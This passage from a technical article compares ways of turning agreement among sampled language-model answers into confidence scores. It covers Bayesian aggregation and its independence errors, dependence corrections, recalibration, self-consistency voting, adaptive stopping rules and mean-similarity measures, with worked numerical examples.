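| 1 | 0.0007 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| 6 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| 7 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| 9 | 0.9991 | 0.9994 |

With nine matches, the two calculations nearly agree, partly by luck. The independent model puts the chance of nine matches at 0.098 for a correct answer, when it is really 0.317, and at 0.00010 for a wrong answer, when it is really 0.00023. Both values are too low by a factor of two or three, so most of the error cancels in the ratio.

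The independent model's largest errors are on answers that match few other samples. It gives an answer with one match a confidence of 0.0007, but such answers are correct 44% of the time, because the correct answer to a hard question is usually in the minority. These errors don't show up in the averages, since the model's mean confidence over all answers is 0.53 and the accuracy is 0.55.

### Two incompatible answers at 0.96

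Bayesian aggregation updates each answer separately, so the results can be inconsistent. Suppose ten samples split evenly between "Olympia" and "Corinth". Each answer has a prior of 0.5, and another sample matches a correct answer with probability 0.6 and a wrong one with probability 0.1. A match then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.1 = 6, and a mismatch has a likelihood ratio of 0.4/0.9 = 0.444.

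Each "Olympia" matches the four other samples that say "Olympia" and differs from the five that say "Corinth". Its odds are 6⁴ × 0.444⁵ = 22.5, which give a confidence of 0.96. The same calculation gives "Corinth" 0.96. At most one of them is correct, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. The samples are split evenly, so neither answer should have a confidence above 0.5.

The contradiction comes from the assumption that similarity depends only on whether the scored answer is correct. When the formula scores "Olympia", it counts five mismatches and gives 0.96 whether the other five samples are all "Corinth" or five different cities. With five different cities, 0.96 might be reasonable, since we expect scattered errors when "Olympia" is correct. But five "Corinth" samples are a serious rival, and the update for "Olympia" uses none of the ten pairs of "Corinth" samples that provide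 the evidence for it.

### Why the ranking can survive

Older research on naive Bayes classifiers explains how a method can rank answers well and still give very poor probabilities. *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss* (Domingos and Pazzani, 1997) considers a classifier with two equally common classes and three pieces of evidence, one of which is a copy of another. The classifier counts the copied evidence twice. If that evidence alone justifies a probability of 0.7 for the first class and the remaining piece alone justifies 0.2, the correct odds for that class are 2.33 × 0.25 = 0.58, but the classifier computes 2.33² × 0.25 = 1.36 and chooses the wrong class.

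This happens only in a narrow range. If the copied evidence gives a probability of 0.7, the classifier chooses wrongly only when the other piece gives one between 0.155 and 0.3. Elsewhere, double counting distorts the probability but leaves it on the same side of 0.5. Domingos and Pazzani give an example in which the classifier estimates a true probability of 0.51 as 0.99 and still makes the best choice of class.

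They also compared naive Bayes with other methods on 28 datasets, many of which had strongly dependent evidence. Naive Bayes was more accurate than C4.5, a standard decision-tree program, on 19 of them. The amount of dependence explained only about 4% of the variation in their difference in accuracy.

Choosing the right class is a weaker requirement than ranking all the answers correctly. Zadrozny and Elkan explain in *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers* that evidence tends to be positively correlated, which pushes naive Bayes scores towards 0 and 1, but that the order of the scores usually remains good. In the simplest case, dependence multiplies every log likelihood ratio by the same factor, such as 3, which makes the confidences far too extreme but leaves their order unchanged.

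If dependence varies between answers, their ranking can change too. In the difficulty example, an answer with one match is more likely to be correct than an answer with six, but the independent model ranks it far lower. The independent model's AUROC over all answers is 0.86, and ranking by the exact probabilities would give 0.93, so a good AUROC doesn't rule out a loss from dependence.

### Dividing the log ratio

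The simplest correction is to add the logarithms of the likelihood ratios as before, divide the sum by 1 + (n − 1)r, and then add the logarithm of the prior odds. Here r is the average correlation between two scores of the same answer.

This is exact when the scores follow normal distributions with mean μ₁ for correct answers and μ₀ for wrong ones, and both groups have the same standard deviation σ and the same correlation r between every pair of scores. Let m be the midpoint of the two means.

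1. The log likelihood ratio of one score s is (μ₁ − μ₀)(s − m)/σ².
2. Adding up n of these gives n(μ₁ − μ₀)(s̄ − m)/σ², where s̄ is the average score. This is the sum under independence.
3. With correlated scores, s̄ still contains all the evidence, because the differences between the scores have the same distribution for correct and wrong answers.
4. The variance of s̄ is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n.
5. The log likelihood ratio of s̄ is (μ₁ − μ₀)(s̄ − m) divided by that variance, which equals the sum in step 2 divided by 1 + (n − 1)r.

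For example, suppose the means are 0.7 and 0.4, σ is 0.2 and the prior is 0.5. If nine scores average 0.65, their log-likelihood ratios sum to 6.75, and the independent model gives a confidence of 0.999. With r = 0.3, we divide that sum by 3.4 to get 1.99, which lowers the confidence to 0.88. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) likewise shows that, when errors are normally distributed, a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

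The user has to estimate r from labelled answers, separately for correct and wrong ones. For yes-or-no matches, r = (s − p²)/(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a match and s is the share of pairs of comparisons in which both are matches. In the difficulty example, this gives (0.67 − 0.773²)/(0.773 × 0.227) = 0.42 for correct answers and 0.05 for wrong ones, with an average of 0.25 when weighted by the number of answers. Pooling correct and wrong answers before calculating r would give 0.36, which is too high because it counts the real difference between the two groups as redundancy.

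The result depends heavily on r. In the normal example, r = 0.2 gives a confidence of 0.93 and r = 0.4 gives 0.83. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* reports similar sensitivity in a general model for combining expert judgments.

Division also cannot change the direction of the evidence. In the difficulty example, we divide by 1 + 8 × 0.25, or about 3. This lowers the confidence after six matches from 0.84 to 0.67, but the exact probability is 0.41, which is below the prior. After nine matches, division lowers the confidence from 0.999 to 0.92, although 0.999 was right. A single r is a poor summary because the two groups have very different correlations. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) warns that the formula for the effective number describes the averaging of standardised errors, and applies directly to raw averages only if all errors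 have the same variance.

### Recalibrating on held-out questions

A user who doesn't want to model the dependence can correct for its effect by recalibrating the method's confidence. To do this, the user compares that confidence with the share of correct answers on held-out labelled questions, then fits a function that maps confidence to accuracy.

Zadrozny and Elkan corrected naive Bayes scores by binning. They sorted the training examples by score, divided them into ten equal groups, and replaced each score with the share of positive examples in its group. They tested this on a charity's records, where the task was to decide which past donors to send a letter costing $0.68. About 5% of the people donated. On the test data, naive Bayes had a mean squared error of 0.1011, worse than the 0.0960 from giving everyone the average probability. Binning reduced the error to 0.0953. When the probabilities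 were used to decide who got a letter, binning raised the profit from $9,531 to $14,642. Writing to everyone would have earned $10,560.

Binning has a cost, since everyone in a group gets the same probability and the ranking inside the group is lost. Two common alternatives are Platt scaling, which fits a logistic regression to the score, and isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function. *Probability Calibration Trees* notes that Platt scaling has worked well for naive Bayes. For Bayesian aggregation, it is better to apply it to the log odds L than to the confidence:

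new confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(αL + β))

A value of α below 1 makes the confidences less extreme, as division does, and β corrects a general tendency for them to be too high or too low. Estimating these two numbers requires fewer labelled questions than estimating values for ten bins.

Platt scaling with a positive α and isotonic regression both assume that a higher score means a higher probability. This is false in the difficulty example, so isotonic regression would give every answer with five matches or fewer the same confidence of 0.20. Its confidence would still be correct for six to nine matches. A separate bin for each number of matches would reproduce the exact probabilities, given enough data.

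Like the fitted prior and curves, a recalibrated confidence applies only to the mixture of questions the user tested. If the user later asks only hard questions, an answer with six matches still gets a confidence of 0.41 but is correct less than 1% of the time. The user also has to recalibrate after changing the number of samples.

### Modelling difficulty

The exact calculation in the difficulty example can be used as a correction. The user assumes a few levels of difficulty, estimates the prior and match probabilities for each, multiplies them within each level, and then adds the products across levels. Each level needs its own estimates, so this method requires more labelled questions. A model with two levels will also fit badly if real difficulty varies continuously.

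Zhang and Martinez use the beta-binomial distribution to let the probability of a positive rating vary continuously between items. Each item's probability is drawn from a Beta distribution, and its repeated ratings are independent only given that probability. Their problem differs slightly from Bayesian aggregation because they infer the true labels from yes-or-no ratings, usually without any labelled items. In 42 combinations of model, prompt and data, the version that assumed independence produced 95% intervals for the rate of false acceptances that never contained the value computed from human labels. On the balanced set of items, the beta-binomial version's 95% intervals contained the true value 90% of the time.

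For Bayesian aggregation, the user replaces the product of match probabilities with a beta-binomial probability, using one mean and one correlation for correct answers and another pair for wrong ones. Including the prior, this takes five parameters. The table applies this method and the other repairs to the difficulty example, assuming perfect estimates of every parameter.

| Matches out of nine | Independent | Divided by 1 + (n − 1)r | Isotonic regression | Beta-binomial | Exact |
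|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 6 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| 9 | 0.999 | 0.92 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 |

The beta-binomial model is better than division for all three counts. It is still wrong for zero and six matches because it treats difficulty as a smooth range, when the questions are of two sharply different kinds.

Other researchers have added item difficulty to the Dawid–Skene model, a 1979 method for inferring true labels from unreliable annotators. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* describes that model as essentially naive Bayes. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) gives each item its own difficulty, power to separate good annotators from bad ones, and chance of a correct guess.

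Without labels, such models need several ratings per item. Zhang and Martinez proved that four are not always enough to determine the error rates and the correlation, while five almost always are. If repeated ratings are always identical, no number is enough. Labels reduce the requirement to two ratings. But when a model accepted correct and wrong responses at nearly the same rate, labels improved the estimate of how many were correct but did not help to identify which ones. Similarly, if correct and wrong answers match other samples about equally often, no correction for dependence will make agreement informative.

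### Normalising over candidate answers

To remove contradictions like the one between "Olympia" and "Corinth", the user can group the samples into distinct answers and make the answers' confidences add up to at most 1. The simplest way is to divide each confidence by the total whenever the total exceeds 1. In the five-against-five example, each answer then gets a confidence of 0.5.

This leaves no room for the possibility that both are wrong. An alternative uses the posterior odds, o, of each distinct answer:

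confidence of an answer = its odds / (1 + the sum of all the odds)

The 1 in the denominator stands for the possibility that none of the answers is correct. With odds of 22.5 each, the two answers have probabilities of 0.49 each, and the remaining 0.02 is the probability that neither is correct.

The two rules can give very different results. If the samples split seven to three, the original confidences are 0.9998 and 0.11. Dividing by the total gives 0.90 and 0.10, while the rule based on odds gives 0.9997 and 0.00003. The second rule keeps the inflated odds, so it needs a correction for dependence first. It is also only an approximation, because the fitted odds compare "this answer is correct" with "this answer is wrong", and the latter includes cases where another candidate is correct.

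Normalising needs no extra labels, but it requires a question with a single correct answer and a reliable way to group the samples. Two different summaries can both be good, so their confidences may legitimately add up to more than 1. Normalising also cannot correct an error that every sample repeats, because there is then only one candidate.

### Dependence between different models

Samples from other models can add evidence that one model's samples lack, but less than their number suggests. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to judge product labels. The average correlation between their errors was 0.36, so the 21 provided about as much evidence as 2.6 independent judges. The correlation was 0.53 within a family of models and 0.34 between families, so adding a model from a new family helps more than adding a new prompt. Varying the prompt can still help a little.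 Yu and colleagues found that it reduced the correlation between samples in 55 of 60 combinations of model and benchmark, by 16% on average. A fall from 0.50 to 0.42 would raise the upper limit on the effective number of independent samples from 2 to 2.4.

*A Bayesian Approach Towards Crowdsourcing the Truths from LLMs* (Yao, Mathew and colleagues, 2024) builds dependence between answers into the aggregation. It extends the Dawid–Skene model to several answers from several language models, and treats each model's probability for an answer as a noisy observation of whether the answer is true. The method gives related answers correlated values, so two wordings of one claim don't count as separate claims. It also estimates each model's reliability and calibration. On three sets of open questions, it was better than existing methods at identifying true answers and at abstaining from false ones.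 Unlike Bayesian aggregation of similarity scores, it requires answer probabilities.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) model the dependence between judges more directly than earlier work in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*. Their model gives each judge a tendency to vote yes and each pair of judges a tendency to vote together. If the pairwise tendencies are the same whichever label is true, the log odds are still a weighted sum of the votes, with weights that allow for the dependence. If they differ, the log odds also contain a term for every pair. They also prove that a method that assumes independence can keep making errors at a constant rate no matter how many judges it uses, even when each judge is better than chance and the best possible method would make almost no errors.

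The experiments used six language models as judges. Compared with a weighted vote that assumed independence, the version with separate pair terms for each label raised accuracy from 0.82 to 0.90 on relevance, from 0.72 to 0.79 on toxicity and from 0.61 to 0.68 on summaries. It used 1,000 to 3,000 unlabelled items per task. These results measure accuracy, so they don't show that the probabilities were calibrated.

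With six judges, this model has 21 parameters for each label, and with 29 comparisons it would have 435. But samples drawn from one model at one temperature are interchangeable, so they can share one voting tendency and one pair tendency. The log odds then depend only on the number of matches, k, and its square, so a user can fit them with a three-parameter logistic regression. Unlike division or isotonic regression, this fit can give higher confidence to an answer with one match than to an answer with five.

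### Signs of failure

A user can often detect dependence from the confidences, for example when they cluster near 0 and 1. Confidences should also be extreme when the evidence is decisive, so the user should check accuracy in both extreme groups. In the difficulty example, the independent model gives 35% of answers a confidence above 0.99, and more than 99% of those are correct. But it also gives 22% of answers a confidence below 0.01, and 34% of those are correct, when fewer than 1% should be.

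Another sign of dependence is that confidence grows with the number of samples while accuracy does not. The user can test for this by scoring the same answers with 5, 10, 20 and 30 samples. If the evidence were independent, more samples would make the confidences both more extreme and more accurate. The table follows an answer in the difficulty example that always matches two thirds of the other samples.

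| Matches | Confidence, independent model | Exact probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 6 of 9 | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| 20 of 30 | 0.99 | 0.17 |

The last case occurs for only about one answer in a thousand, but the two columns move in opposite directions. In the independent model, each further match counts as evidence that the answer is correct. The exact calculation also includes the mismatches, which make it increasingly certain that the question is hard.

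Two checks can locate the cause. If the confidences of incompatible answers to the same question often sum to more than 1, the separate updates are inconsistent with each other. This check needs no labels. If the scores of correct answers alone are still strongly correlated within questions, the fitted model is counting shared evidence more than once. Balasubramanian and colleagues recommend a similar test for leftover correlation before moving to a more complex model.

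## Comparison with counting matching answers

Unlike counting how many samples give the same answer, Bayesian aggregation needs labelled questions, fitted parameters and corrections for dependence. The two methods rank answers in the same order if any two answers either match or don't and the number of samples is fixed.

### The share of samples as confidence

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the standard counting method, which they called self-consistency, in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They had a model reason through each problem many times and took the most common final answer. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, Google's PaLM-540B got 56.5% right with a single answer at temperature 0, and 74.4% with a vote over 40 samples. The share of samples that gave the winning answer was also highly correlated with accuracy, so they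 suggested using it as an estimate of uncertainty. If seven of ten samples give "Olympia" and three give "Corinth", self-consistency returns "Olympia" with a confidence of 0.7.

Counting requires a program that can tell whether two answers are the same. This is easy for multiple-choice letters, and for numbers once the program treats "0.5" and "1/2" as equal. Wang and colleagues' prompts led the model to introduce its final answer with "The answer is", and for arithmetic their program took the first number after those words. Exact matching can also work for computer code if the program compares what the code does, for instance by counting two database queries as a match if they return the same results. Exact matching doesn't work for summaries, because two good summaries rarely have the same wording.

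Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, tested the share of matching answers as a confidence score on nine sets of reasoning questions. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. For GPT-4, the share scored 0.119, while the confidence GPT-4 stated as a percentage scored 0.181. They drew 40 samples per question but saw notable improvements with as few as three to five.

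The share of sampled answers that match the most common one does not depend on how the other votes are split. In Lyu and colleagues' example, the confidence is 0.5 both when the top two answers get 50% and 49% of the votes and when the leading answer gets 50% and the rest are spread evenly over nine others. The gap between the top two answers is 0.01 in the first case and 0.44 in the second. Using this gap as the confidence improved GPT-4's Brier score only slightly, to 0.114, and for most of the open models they tested, the gap did worse than the share.

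### Proof that the posterior ranks answers as the count does

Let q₁ be the probability that a correct answer matches another sample, and q₀ the probability that a wrong answer does, with q₁ > q₀. Suppose an answer matches k of the n other samples. In Bhattacharjya and colleagues' formula, each match multiplies the odds by q₁/q₀ and each mismatch multiplies them by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). Taking logarithms gives

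ln(posterior odds) = ln(p0/(1 − p0)) + k · ln(q₁/q₀) + (n − k) · ln((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀))

Collecting the terms that contain k turns this into a straight line, A + Bk, where

A = ln(p0/(1 − p0)) + n · ln((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀))

B = ln(q₁(1 − q₀) / (q₀(1 − q₁)))

The confidence is 1/(1 + e^−(A + Bk)), a logistic function of the count k. Since q₁ > q₀, 1 − q₀ is also greater than 1 − q₁, so the fraction inside B is above 1 and B is positive. For a fixed n, an answer with more matches therefore always has higher confidence, and answers with equal counts tie. The two methods choose the same answer to every question and have the same AUROC.

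Suppose q₁ is 0.7, q₀ is 0.3, the prior is 0.5, and an answer matches six of nine others. Each match multiplies the odds by 7/3 and each mismatch by 3/7, so the posterior odds are (7/3)⁶ × (3/7)³ = (7/3)³ = 12.7. The confidence is 12.7/13.7, or 0.93, while the share of matches is 6/9, or 0.67. (The share of all ten samples is 0.7, because the answer also counts as a vote for itself.)

The table repeats the calculation for other counts, and for a model whose answers agree more often whether they are right or wrong.

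| Matches out of nine | Share of matches | Confidence, match probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 | Confidence, match probabilities 0.9 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.0008 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.15 |
| 7 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.97 |

All three columns rise together, but six matches are strong evidence of correctness for one model and strong evidence of error for the other. The share doesn't show this difference because it contains no information about how often either model is right. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes self-consistency as a measure of how strongly a model favours its answer, which tends to track correctness but is not the probability that the answer is correct.

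The proof also means that the user can turn a count into a probability without the Bayesian model. With n fixed, the prior and the two match probabilities affect the confidence only through A and B. A logistic regression of correctness on the count estimates A and B directly, without assuming that the matches are independent.

The two rankings can differ if the number of samples varies. With match probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, an answer that matches three of four others has a larger share of matches (0.75) than one that matches six of nine, but a lower posterior (0.84 compared with 0.93). The rankings can also differ if the user sets a separate prior for each subject. With the same match probabilities, six matches in a subject with a prior of 0.8 give a confidence of 0.98, while seven matches in a subject with a prior of 0.1 give 0.88.

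### What graded similarity adds

A count treats a near miss and a complete mismatch alike. Suppose two answers each have three similarity scores, and any score above 0.5 counts as a match. One answer scores 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4, and the other scores 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, so each has two matches. If scores follow Beta(4,2) for correct answers and Beta(2,4) for wrong ones, the likelihood ratios multiply to 114 for the first answer and 0.32 for the second. With a prior of 0.5, the confidences are 0.99 and 0.24.

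If the two curves are right and the scores are independent, a yes-or-no comparison provides about 55% as much evidence as a graded one. Under these curves, 81% of a correct answer's scores are above the 0.5 cut-off, compared with 19% of a wrong answer's. For a correct answer, the log likelihood ratio therefore averages 0.92 per yes-or-no comparison, compared with 1.67 per graded comparison.

This advantage depends on whether the degree of similarity between answers is related to their correctness. It plausibly is for summaries and database queries, where two answers can partly match. For numerical answers it usually isn't, since "1,250" is no more likely to be correct because another sample is "1,251". When nearly all the scores are 0 or 1, as for short factual answers, the graded version gives almost the same ranking as the count.

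### The most likely answer and the correct answer

Samples directly show which answer a model is most likely to give, but more samples may not help determine whether that answer is correct.

Suppose a model answers "Corinth" 60% of the time and "Olympia", the correct answer, 40% of the time. One sample is correct with probability 0.4. A majority vote is correct with probability 0.27 over nine samples and about 0.02 over 101 samples. As the number of samples grows, we become nearly certain that "Corinth" is the model's most likely answer, and the vote almost always returns it even though it is wrong.

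*Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes this effect in general. When a wrong answer is more probable than the correct one, the chance that a vote recovers the correct answer falls exponentially with the number of samples. The number of such questions can be estimated from labelled questions, but not from agreement among unlabelled samples.

For some models, such questions are common. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) grouped hard science questions by how strongly a small model's samples agreed. In the group with the strongest agreement, the most common answer was correct 52.5% of the time for a Qwen model and 28.6% for a Llama model, which was more accurate in its group with the weakest agreement. Ding found a positive relationship between agreement and correctness for GPT-4.1 models in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark,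 but the rank correlation never exceeded 0.6.

Several methods whose descriptions use the words "Bayesian" or "confidence" estimate only the probability that an answer is the model's most likely one. They are designed to reduce the number of samples needed and do this well, but a user who reads a score of 0.95 as a 95% chance that the answer is correct will often be misled.

### Stopping rules

*Let's Sample Step by Step* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) introduced Adaptive-Consistency, an early method of this kind. It draws one sample at a time and stops when the leading answer is very likely to stay ahead. The stopping rule uses only the two largest counts, v₁ and v₂. It initially treats every split between the two answers as equally plausible, so after the votes, the leader's long-run share of the votes for these two answers follows a Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1) distribution. Sampling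 stops when the probability that this share exceeds one half is above 0.95.

If all the samples agree, this probability is 1 − 0.5^(v₁ + 1). It is 0.94 after three samples and 0.97 after four, so sampling stops at four. With one dissenting vote, the leading answer needs six votes for sampling to stop. A vote of seven to three gives 0.89, so sampling continues.

Averaged over 17 datasets and three models, Adaptive-Consistency used 3.3 times fewer samples than a fixed budget, and accuracy fell by less than 0.1%. Its calculations don't use the correct answer. If every sample is "Corinth", the rule stops after four samples, with a calculated probability of 0.97. Aggarwal and colleagues expect it to fail wherever self-consistency fails.

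Huang, Ma and Zhou (2026), in *Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers*, reduce the number of samples further by using a better prior. Their prior describes the shape of the answer distribution, such as 70% for the most likely answer and 30% for the other, without specifying which answer is which. With two possible answers, whose probabilities are p₁ and 1 − p₁, the optimal rule stops when the leader is ahead by at least

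ln((1 − δ)/δ) / ln(p₁/(1 − p₁))

votes, where δ is the accepted chance of picking the less likely answer. For p₁ = 0.7 and δ = 0.05 this is 3.5, so the rule stops at a lead of four. A score of seven to three is therefore enough, with a posterior of 0.97, although Adaptive-Consistency would go on sampling.

With more possible answers, computing the exact posterior requires considering every way of assigning the observed answers to the probabilities in the prior, which quickly becomes impractical. Huang and colleagues instead track the two largest counts and combine the rest. They prove that, when the shape is known, this needs no more samples than the exact rule in the limit of very high confidence. In a simulation with eight possible answers, the most likely with probability 0.5, their rule needed an average of 12.4 samples at a target of 95%, compared with 24.6 for Adaptive-Consistency.

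The shape for a new question is usually unknown, so Huang and colleagues also tested a version that learns a set of plausible shapes from other questions. With GPT-4o mini and a 99% target, it used 5.1 samples per question on a set of commonsense questions, compared with 7.6 for Adaptive-Consistency. It found the model's most likely answer 99.6% of the time, but its answers were correct only 85.8% of the time. The 99% target was therefore accurate as a confidence in finding the most likely answer, but much too high as a confidence in correctness. They leave open how to extend the method to questions whose most likely answer is wrong.

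Letting a rule decline to answer doesn't prevent confident wrong answers either. In *BARS*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) developed a rule that can refuse when the samples are too divided to identify the most likely answer within the budget. On MATH, a set of competition problems, 82.5% of the answers it gave were correct, but it refused about half of the difficult problems. They state that the rule identifies a wrong majority answer as confidently as a right one.

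### Posteriors from the confidence of each sample

CGES, short for confidence-guided early stopping, does aim at the probability of correctness. Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues (2025), in *CGES*, attach a confidence score to each sample, usually computed from its token probabilities, and combine the scores into a posterior over the candidate answers. Their derivation makes four assumptions:

1. The samples for a question, with their confidence scores, are independent draws from the same distribution.
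2. Before sampling, each of the K candidates is equally likely to be correct.
3. The model gives the correct answer with a probability equal to the sample's confidence score, c, and the wrong candidates share the remaining probability equally.
4. The confidence scores have the same overall distribution whichever candidate is correct.

We score each candidate by multiplying a factor of c for every sample that gives it and a factor of (1 − c)/(K − 1) for every sample that gives another answer. We then divide each score by the total over all candidates, so the scores add up to 1. Two incompatible answers therefore can't both score 0.96, as they can when Bayesian aggregation scores each answer separately.

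Suppose the candidates are "Olympia", "Corinth" and a category for anything else, so K is 3. Two samples are "Corinth" with confidence 0.4 and one is "Olympia" with confidence 0.9.

- Olympia: 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.081
- Corinth: 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.008
- Anything else: 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.0045

"Olympia" gets 0.081/0.0935, or 0.87, despite losing the vote two to one.

CGES is in effect a weighted vote. A sample with confidence c multiplies the odds of its answer against any other candidate by c(K − 1)/(1 − c), so the weight of its vote is the logarithm of that factor. If every sample has the same confidence, above 1/K, CGES ranks the answers by their counts. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) derives the same weight for combining different models, with each model's accuracy in place of c, and proves that this weight is optimal in that setting.

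The third assumption is the least realistic. On a question with four options, it implies that two wrong answers match a third of the time, whereas Althoubi measured 65% or more for the smaller Qwen3 model on GPQA Diamond. The assumption also requires the confidence scores to be exactly right on every question. Aghazadeh and colleagues acknowledge that real scores are noisier, which makes the formula a "scoring rule" that may not equal the true posterior. They prove that it still converges on the correct answer if each new sample, on average, adds more to the correct answer's log score than to any wrong answer's. If some wrong answer gains more on average, the correct answer's score converges to 0.

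CGES stops when the top score passes a threshold. If all four assumptions hold, a threshold of 0.95 limits the chance of error to 5% whenever CGES stops before reaching its sampling limit. With real confidence scores, the threshold only sets the trade-off between accuracy and the number of answers sampled.

The researchers tested CGES with two 7-billion-parameter models on five benchmarks, allowing up to 16 samples per question. The most efficient version that used token probabilities drew 6.7 samples on average and was right 72.5% of the time, compared with 73.0% for a vote over all 16. Adaptive-Consistency drew 8.6 samples and was right 72.6% of the time. These savings may be optimistic, because the researchers reported the lowest threshold that kept accuracy within 0.2 percentage points of the full vote, while a user has to choose the threshold in advance. No threshold met that standard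 on GPQA, because the confidence scores barely separated correct answers from wrong ones. CGES drew 12.4 samples there and was right 47.9% of the time, compared with 50.0% for the full vote.

*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) notes that even a perfectly calibrated confidence score is useless for weighting votes if it reflects only the question's difficulty, because every answer to the question then gets the same weight. In tests of nine models, the best score was higher for the correct answer in 62% of pairs of a correct and a wrong answer to the same question. A vote weighted by this score over 10 samples matched a plain vote over 18.6 samples. When both votes used 10 samples, the weighted vote was only 1.1% more accurate in relative terms. Althoubi found no significant improvement over plain voting in any of 280 combinations of method,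 model and benchmark.

### Counting and stated confidence in reasoning models

Counting takes a lot of compute with reasoning models because every vote requires another long run. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del and colleagues measured how much each extra sample helps. They tested three open reasoning models on 17 tasks and asked the models to state their confidence with each answer. The table gives the average AUROC for the share of samples that gave the winning answer, for stated confidence, and for the plain average of the two. With several samples, stated confidence is averaged over the runs that gave the winning answer.

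| Method | Samples | Mathematics | Other science and technical subjects | Humanities and other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of samples | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Share of samples | 5 | 0.761 | 0.732 | 0.693 |
| Share of samples | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Both | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
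| Both | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Two samples either agree or disagree, so the share of matching answers can divide the questions into only two groups. Eight samples allow finer distinctions and raise the share's AUROC by about 0.08 or 0.09 in every subject area. But combining two samples with stated confidence works better than using eight samples with either score alone. Del and colleagues therefore recommend drawing two samples and using both scores. The weights hardly matter, as long as both scores get some weight.

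The two scores complement each other because they make different errors. Their rank correlation is lowest with few samples and in mathematics, which is also where combining them helps most. One exception to the general pattern is law questions, where stated confidence was weak, with an AUROC of 0.594 after eight samples, compared with 0.668 for the share.

These figures measure discrimination only, so the average of the two scores is not a probability of correctness. A user can get one by fitting a logistic regression to both scores on labelled questions. A user can also multiply a likelihood ratio for stated confidence into the Bayesian posterior, but this would count some of the evidence twice, because the two scores become more correlated as the number of samples grows.

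### When counting is enough

Counting is enough when a program can match the answers exactly, every question gets the same number of samples, and the user only needs to choose an answer or decide which questions to check first. In that case, the yes-or-no Bayesian model would lead to the same choices.

If the user also needs a probability, recalibration on labelled questions works for counts too. The user can measure accuracy separately at each count if there are many labelled questions, but a logistic regression on the count is better if there are few.

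Bayesian aggregation is more useful when the number of samples varies between questions. It is also worth trying for summaries, queries and other long outputs, where exact matches are rare but partial similarity may be informative.

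## Comparison with averaging, clustering and graph methods

When sampled answers rarely match exactly, the simplest way to use partial similarity is to take an answer's mean similarity to the other samples as the confidence in that answer. Averaging needs no labelled questions or fitted curves, so Bayesian aggregation has to outperform it to justify the extra labelling and fitting.

### Averages of similarity

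The mean similarity is the same measure as the degree score that Lin and colleagues took from graph theory, except that theirs also counts each answer's similarity to itself. They treat the answers to a question as points in a network, where the strength of each link is the similarity of the two answers it connects. An answer's score is the total strength of its links, including a link of strength 1 to itself, divided by the number of answers. With ten answers, a mean similarity of 0.63 to the other nine therefore becomes (1 + 9 × 0.63)/10, or 0.67. Including self-similarity doesn't change the ranking when the number of samples is fixed.

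Lin and colleagues also average the agreement over all pairs of answers to score the whole question. On a set of trivia questions, the accuracy of LLaMA, an early open model, rose from 62% to around 90% when they kept only the half of the questions with the highest agreement.

Xiao and colleagues compared the arithmetic mean with the geometric mean and the harmonic mean, which is n divided by the sum of 1/s over the n scores. The harmonic mean gives even more weight to low scores than the geometric mean does. For the five similarities in the earlier worked example, the three means are 0.63, 0.60 and 0.55. The table gives the AUROC of each mean and of two methods that need token probabilities.

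| Confidence score | CoQA (questions about a passage) | Spider (database requests) | TriviaQA (trivia) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Geometric mean | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Average token probability | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| Probability the model gives to "True" when asked about the answer | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

All three means beat both alternatives. The geometric and harmonic means beat the arithmetic mean by 0.02 or 0.03 on two of the three datasets, which is a modest gain given that results varied by about 0.01 between random halves of the data. Bayesian aggregation with Beta curves also ranks answers by geometric means, so a user may be able to get some of its advantage over the arithmetic mean without labels. As with the Beta curves, the user first has to deal with similarities of exactly 0, since a single one makes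 both the geometric and the harmonic mean 0.

### Why a mean similarity is not a probability

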